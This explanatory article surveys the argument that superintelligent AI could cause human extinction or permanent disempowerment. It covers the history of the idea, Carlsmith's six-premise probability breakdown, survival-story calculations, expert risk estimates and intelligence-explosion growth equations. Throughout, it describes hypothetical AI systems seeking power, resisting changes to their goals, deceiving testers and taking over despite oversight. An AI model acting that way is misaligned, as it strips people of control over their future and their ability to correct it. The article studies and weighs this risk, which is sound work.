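# The argument that superintelligent AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, and the analogies used to convey it

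## What the claim is and how it arose

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction or permanently deprive people of control over their future. The idea is older than the electronic computer, but for most of its history it interested few people besides novelists, mathematicians and philosophers. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies and some of the most cited scientists in the field signed a public warning about it. In 2025, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone became a bestseller. Other researchers think the danger is remote or doubt that the reasoning is sound.

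The argument is roughly that companies are trying to build AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, and if they succeed, progress will probably continue past the human level. Nobody yet knows a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. A system that plans, invents and persuades better than any person, while working toward some other goal, may have reason to push people aside, and people may be unable to stop it. Some people accept parts of this argument but disagree about others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set it out as numbered premises with a probability for each.

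### Versions of the claim

Researchers are usually concerned with *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them. The difference matters because an AI system could have a reason to take control without having a reason to kill everyone. People also might not recognize such a loss when it happens. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "false utopia", a world that people might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

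People also disagree about how likely any of this is. The weakest claim is that it is possible, which may be enough to justify precautions when the stakes are this high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, makes a much stronger claim. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, fall somewhere in between. MIRI quotes him offering 10% within twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, and then, in April 2024, putting the risk above 50%.

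These numbers are estimates of different things, so they are easy to misuse. MIRI's estimate is conditional on governments doing little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance of extinction if a company builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 30% chance that any company ever does so. Their overall estimate of extinction by this path is 27% (0.9 × 0.3), which will sound moderate in a newspaper even though they agree with MIRI about the technology.

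The extinction argument is mostly about *takeover*, in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against people's wishes. *Misuse*, in which a person or group directs AI to harmful ends, might also end in catastrophe, but it requires no failure of control, since the AI may work exactly as its owners intended. For example, Bostrom warned in 2003 of developers who would build a superintelligence to serve only themselves.

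### The basic concepts

*Superintelligence* is AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom defined it similarly in 2003. His definition excluded IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing. It also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

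An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some result. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply feelings. MIRI's usual example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which switches to another plan when one is blocked and plays to win whatever its opponent does. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, likewise uses "aim" to mean making choices and plans to reach a particular state of the world, such as checkmate. Checkmate is a chess program's *final goal*, pursued for its own sake, and capturing the opponent's queen is an *instrumental goal*, pursued as a means to checkmate.

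*Misalignment* means that an AI system has goals or tendencies its makers did not intend and would not want. In a spam filter, this is a nuisance. The argument depends on a system being misaligned, superintelligent and an agent, and much of the dispute is over whether one system will have all three properties.

How a system could acquire unintended goals depends on how people make it. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input text into an output. Training adjusts these numbers, usually in three stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the network works through a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability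 of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty. Predicting text well requires grammar, many facts and some reasoning, so the network acquires these in the process. After pretraining, though, it only continues whatever text it is given.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns the language model into an assistant. People compare answers and pick the better ones, and a second network learns from their choices to predict which answers people rate highly. Training then moves the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. The result is a *persona*, the character a language model presents. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming job, often over many steps, an automatic check scores the result, and training strengthens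 whatever led to a good score. This stage does the most to turn a language model into an agent.

Engineers never write a goal directly into the network. In a television interview that MIRI quotes, Hinton compared the work to "designing the principle of evolution." People designed the learning algorithm, he said, and it used data to produce a network that they do not really understand.

### From Butler to Bostrom

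In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, signing as "Cellarius", sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler argued that machines evolve as animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, so humanity is breeding its own successor. In time man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build and repair them, though Butler saw that this protection might lapse if machines learned to reproduce by themselves. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since the letter also discusses courtship between steam engines, but it is a clear early statement of the idea that machines could disempower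 humanity without causing its extinction.

In 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by turning off its power at strategic moments, he thought they "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, said more than Butler or Turing had in these passages about what the machines would be trying to do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he set out to refute the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, which people had used to dismiss Butler. Checkers programs of the day revised their own strategy from records of past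 games, and after ten to twenty hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Such machines also worked so fast that human criticism might come long after it was useful. Wiener imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for scoring the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. He therefore warned people to make "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose they really have. The mismatch he described is now called misalignment.

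The other half of the modern argument, runaway improvement, came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good proposed that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would lead either to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with a baby's would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it for an improved design. Good's guess for the date was 1978. The best-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), argues that such a machine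 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*.

Readers quote that famous proviso more often than the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. For decades, several of the people who described the danger most clearly also wanted such a machine built. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains most of the modern argument for the danger. A superintelligence need not have humanlike motives and might have an arbitrary final goal, such as making paperclips. It would resist any change to that goal, because an agent judges its options by its current goals, and adopting different ones would nearly always make those harder to achieve. Yet Bostrom ended by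 recommending that superintelligence be developed with great care but "as soon as possible", since it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with MIRI, took a similar position at first. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that an AI could endanger people through indifference, because it might have other uses for the energy and other resources they need to survive. They doubted that a restrictive global treaty could be enforced and proposed building "Friendly AI" instead. MIRI now asks for a worldwide halt, seemingly in large part because the way people make AI has changed. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that people might be able to inspect an AI's code to establish what it was trying to do, just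 as they might inspect Deep Blue and find that it searches for winning positions, but neural networks have no such code to read.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger readership and centred them on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) thought the book had refuted the view that the risk could be ignored, but did not think it had settled how fast AI would improve. The economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might hit "a kind of wall" of growing complexity.

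### The 2023 statement and the 2025 book

Eight years later Bengio signed the best-known public warning on the subject, a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW printed the statement in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, lists Hinton and Bengio, the chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), and executives from Microsoft and Google. It also notes that Meta was missing.

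The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. Because it is so short, it gives no probability, date or mechanism, and a person who puts the risk at 2% and a person who puts it at 95% could both sign it. It is therefore good evidence that leading figures in the field took extinction seriously as a possibility, but almost no evidence for the claim that extinction is nearly certain, although MIRI quotes it when arguing for that claim.

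The version of the argument that treats catastrophe as nearly certain is stated most fully for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Little, Brown, 16 September 2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence by anything like present methods, everyone everywhere will die, because sufficiently capable AI will develop goals that conflict with human interests and humanity would lose the conflict decisively. The book describes one possible extinction scenario at length and then explains what survival would take. The publisher lists it as an instant New York Times bestseller. A review in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, judged the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before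 the first superhuman system arrives.

### Argument and framing

In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues promised "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". Yudkowsky's best-known book, published fifteen years later, has a story in the middle. One reason is that superintelligence does not exist yet, so anyone who wants to convey what it might be like has to borrow from things that do exist or make something up. Another is that the intended readers have changed. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a split among people worried about AI between incrementalists, who favour a moderate tone that keeps them on good terms with industry, government and universities, and MIRI, which believes that the public has tired of careful messaging and might respond to a plain, unhedged case.

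The use of analogies predates all of them. Wiener explained machines that follow instructions literally through the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's tale of a monkey's paw that grants wishes with terrible consequences. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) introduced Fortune readers to the subject with the apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Good found it curious that people so seldom raised the point about an intelligence explosion outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted in the blog post *Good 1964*).

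An argument has premises and a conclusion, and a critic can answer it only by denying a premise or showing that the conclusion does not follow. *Framing* presents an issue so that some features stand out and others recede. The 2023 statement is nearly all framing. Its signatories set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which placed it among dangers that governments already manage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* concluded from this comparison that the world has cooperated on nuclear risk and can do so again. The comparison makes less prominent the feature that MIRI considers decisive. In MIRI's view, superintelligence would be an intelligent adversary in its own right, unlike ordinary technology, however powerful.

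Analogies can fall on either side of this line. An analogy compares a familiar thing, the *source*, with an unfamiliar one, the *target*. MIRI's researchers warn readers against relying on analogies for AI, but also use many. One describes a tiger trained not to bite, which has learned the consequences of biting but has not come to care about its trainer. The tiger vividly illustrates the premise that rewarding behaviour need not instil the values behind it, but adds no support for that premise.

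MIRI uses horses as a counterexample to an argument from comparative advantage, the economic law that even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. Some optimists infer from this law that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with. MIRI replies that people did not go on "trading" with horses once they had cars. This reply depends on the comparison, so a critic could answer part of the argument by showing that people would have something to offer a superintelligence that horses could not offer car owners. The comparison with tigers is only an illustration, so showing that language models are unlike tigers would not answer the argument.

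## The argument in steps, and the odds people put on it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to put a probability on the argument, which it breaks into six premises. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, a year he chose because many readers, or their children, would live to see whether he was right. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

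The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people. An APS system need not be superintelligent, since it might be worse than people at many other tasks.

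| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility: people become able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
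| 4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each percentage in the middle column assumes that the premises above it are true. The 40% for alignment difficulty, for instance, applies to a world in which people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to do so. This is what allows Carlsmith to multiply:

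0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises.

The third premise says that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that companies would still want to release. Even if safe systems are very hard to build, the premise would be false if testing always exposed the unsafe ones, because few companies would then want to release them. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system was actively deceiving its testers, which is partly why he put the premise's probability no higher than 40%.

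A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In the right-hand column, the chance of damage on that scale is 13.5%, but the chance of permanent disempowerment is 5.4%, so Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not recover from such a disaster. The last premise is largely a moral judgment. Someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future of their own, perhaps because they would be conscious and happy, would give it less than 95%.

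### How far the answer moves

Doubling any one of the six probabilities doubles the result. If alignment difficulty goes from 40% to 80%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 10.3%, and if disempowerment also goes from 40% to 80%, it rises to 20.6%. If both are 20%, it falls to 1.3%. Two people who disagree about only these two premises can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of sixteen.

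The probabilities of some premises also change over time. A reader who now treats the first two as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets an overall estimate of 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, though he did not publish a new figure for each premise.

### Why MIRI's answer is so much higher

In *The Problem*, MIRI makes four claims: AI progress will not stop at the human level, superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. From these it concludes that extinction is the expected outcome.

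The first three claims correspond roughly to Carlsmith's premises about possibility, incentives and alignment difficulty, and the fourth combines power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe. MIRI's estimate of more than 90% assumes that nobody stops the technology, so it is best compared with the 9.9% that Carlsmith's numbers give when the first two premises are treated as certain. That figure rises to 24.7% if alignment difficulty is also certain, to 61.8% if disempowerment is too, and to 95% if power-seeking is as well. No single premise explains the gap, because to get above 90%, a person has to be very confident that alignment will fail, that the failure will lead to a serious attempt to gain power, and that people will be unable to reverse it.

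Part of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. Carlsmith did not assume a sudden jump in ability, and he thought that early failures might frighten people into recalls, regulation or even worldwide bans. MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which would leave little time for such responses. Lessons from weaker systems might then come too late or not apply to stronger ones.

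In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) picks out much the same points. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thinks this confidence is premature, because humanity might use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, and because a misaligned AI might face billions of other capable AI systems as well as people.

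Short arguments also tend to leave out quantities. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, grants that training will probably never give an AI system exactly human values. But people's values also differ, and most people would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's values shaped the future. An AI system's values would only need to be close enough to human values, and nobody knows how close that is. The claim that superintelligence will have "the wrong goals" could be true even if the difference were too small to cause a catastrophe.

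### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive, and describe four main ways:

- *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
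- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: some powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Doom requires all four to fail. If *s*₁ is the chance of a technical plateau, *s*₂ the chance of a cultural plateau given that there is no technical one, and so on, then

P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)

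It is like tossing four weighted coins, one after another, when a single head is enough to save everyone. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
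| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine about each way of surviving, and by a factor of 6,561 about doom. A person who puts every survival story somewhere between 5% and 25% should expect doom with a probability between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32.)

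Cappelen and colleagues like this method because it makes optimists explain why they expect humanity to survive. Stories of survival can be speculative, just like stories of destruction. Suppose someone is 80% sure that one plateau or the other will save us. To keep the risk below 5%, they must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau did (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). Cappelen and colleagues consider this overconfident and conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

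Their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because "doom" here includes near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the period is a few thousand years. The length of the period matters a great deal because oversight has to keep working throughout. If the risk of disaster were 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 4% by 2070 and about 86% over two thousand years. Someone could therefore accept all the paper's long-run claims and still think the risk this century is small.

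### Where multiplying goes wrong

The probability that several things all happen is a product of conditional probabilities, but people are bad at estimating those probabilities. Carlsmith warned that it is hard to properly imagine that all the earlier premises are true, so people may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

The survival table shows how large this error can be. Someone who thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 33%, the average of the pessimist's 65.6% and the strong optimist's figure of almost zero. That person also gives each survival story, taken by itself, a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances together gives only 6.25%, the moderate optimist's figure. The multiplication is wrong because each failure is also evidence that the pessimist is right. After the first story fails,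 the chance that the second also fails rises from 50% to 82%.

The number of premises also affects the result. People dislike giving any premise a probability close to 100%, so adding premises tends to push the result down. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to about 35%. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think this proved much, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide steps that all have to happen.

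A list of steps can also leave out routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and he did not count misuse at all. Cappelen and colleagues instead list ways humanity might survive, so any they left out would make their figures for doom too high. They suggest adding a fifth factor for this.

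All of this makes the decimal places meaningless. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also had a more general doubt because the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and no adjustment to the premises removes that doubt. Breaking the argument into premises is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding who is right.

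### Recent estimates

Most people who state a probability do not explain how they reached it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned with a warning about AI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. His estimate was about future systems, and he called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

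Others in the field have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined its board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that a person would have as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which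 is a different outcome from the death of "all humans" that Hubinger described.

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He put the chance over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is higher than his 10% estimate for the same period because AI could be capable of taking over without doing so.

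Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reported that Hinton told the same Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) had given his estimate as 10–20%. In April 2024 he had said more than 50%, so it matters which statement a journalist picks. Axios also quoted Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

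These people are not a random sample, and expert estimates vary so widely that anyone can find one to support either alarm or reassurance. The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

The survey that researchers were still using in November 2026 dates from 2023. In it, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The researchers disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

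The same survey produced other headline figures because its organisers asked about the risk in several ways. If AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses this figure in its case for halting development. A campaigner who quotes the 38% and a sceptic who quotes the 5% are both reporting the survey accurately.

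The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their mean estimate before it started was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. Part of the gap may be because the organisers changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years later, but people who attend such an event are probably also more worried about extinction risk than most.

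Kauk also put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from text that probably included published estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to things like surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to be making an independent judgment. More expensive models gave higher figures, about 13% against 7% for the cheapest, but that could have several causes.

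### Why the numbers differ and what they leave open

Many of these people are answering different questions. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, Christiano's are for takeover within one or three years, and Carlsmith's is for existential catastrophe by 2070. Some figures assume that nobody slows down, and others include the chance that somebody does. Even one person's figures can be hard to combine. Christiano gives 10% for one year and 50% for three, but a steady 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years. If his two figures rest on the same assumptions, he must expect the yearly risk to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years.

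People disagree even when they answer the same question. Kauk notes that experts in the subject and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, give odds that differ by roughly a factor of ten. The superforecasters earned their records on questions that have since been resolved, often within months or a few years, and it is unclear how much this skill helps with an event that has never happened. The experts know more about AI, but some chose the field because they were already worried.

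The numbers are also judgments rather than measurements. An engineer can estimate how often a type of aircraft crashes by counting crashes, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Axios points out that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. The public tends to hear it as a measured rate, like the rate of plane crashes. Agreement between experts doesn't prove very much either, because they read the same arguments and one another's estimates.

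Some well-informed people give no number. According to Axios, Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, said that AI could cause human extinction within a few years and that the company's more senior employees tended to be more worried. He did not give odds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers read up on the subject in 2026 and joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the risk.

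Gowers still thinks the work is worth doing. He cites the argument of Jacob Tsimerman, the institute's founder, that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by just 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the total risk is 5% or 50%, but it depends on how much the mathematicians would lower the risk, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

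## How AI could come to exceed human ability by far

People often treat two claims about superintelligence as one. The first is that machine ability need not stop at the human level. The second is that AI able to do AI research could make progress accelerate, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". MIRI accepts both claims, but someone could accept only the first and expect AI to surpass people more gradually.

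### Why ability need not stop at the human level

Biology limits human intelligence in ways that do not apply to computers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a much wider canal would make it hard to walk, which limited how far evolution could enlarge the brain. MIRI points out that engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Language models already write far faster than any person, though faster switching doesn't make a computer ten million times faster at thinking.

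The ability to copy AI systems may matter more than their speed. Once a company has trained a system that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, or anything from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainties. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 a model uses to do a day's worth of a human researcher's work. It assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current systems.

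Copies can also share what they learn. When one person masters a subject, colleagues still have to study it themselves, but a company can retrain a network once and give every copy the result. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI system could do the equivalent of a million years' study in a branch of mathematics that is only five years old.

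The board game Go is the usual example of how machines can improve well past the human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games or strategy and surpassed every human player in three days. Go suits machines unusually well, however, because the rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself without limit. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has similarly relied on computers often being able to check the answers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that ability may level off where nobody can check answers easily. AI ability is also uneven across tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete in hours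 or days.

There must be some limit to ability. Ord says that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, could not predict every chaotic system, and could lose a game sufficiently stacked against it. But none of these limits is obviously close to the human level. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. If that is even nearly right, the brain is evidence that language models could learn much more efficiently.

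### Good's argument as an equation

The explosion that Good predicted depends on a feedback loop. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also be better at improving machines. But not every feedback loop leads to an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first commercially successful plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were working on the next copier. Copiers therefore helped improve copiers, but the effect was tiny and soon faded.

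A simple equation separates the two cases. If *A* is AI ability and *t* is time, then

dA/dt = cAʳ

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *r* determines how strongly the pace of improvement depends on the ability already reached. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) |
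|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

When *r* is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with *r* at 1.5 the equation gives infinite ability after about 3.4 years.

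Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite, and takes such a result as a sign that some other limit must take over first. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a good precedent. In 1960, researchers fitted this kind of curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. Population had been growing in roughly that way, but then the growth slowed. AI progress could likewise accelerate for a while and then level off, so the extinction argument depends on how capable AI becomes before that happens.

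A value of *r* below 1 would not hold AI at the human level either, because the equation describes software improvements on a fixed stock of chips, and companies keep buying more.

### What *r* stands for

Economists have a standard model of research that gives *r* a concrete meaning:

dA/dt = δLᵝ′A^(1−β), with β′ written below as λ

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

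Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling *A* doubles the amount of AI labour, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many copies. Then *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

So *r* is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 only if λ is greater than β. This means progress accelerates if better AI adds to research faster than research gets harder.

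Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, use earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes *r* 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, and progress that now takes a year would take five weeks.

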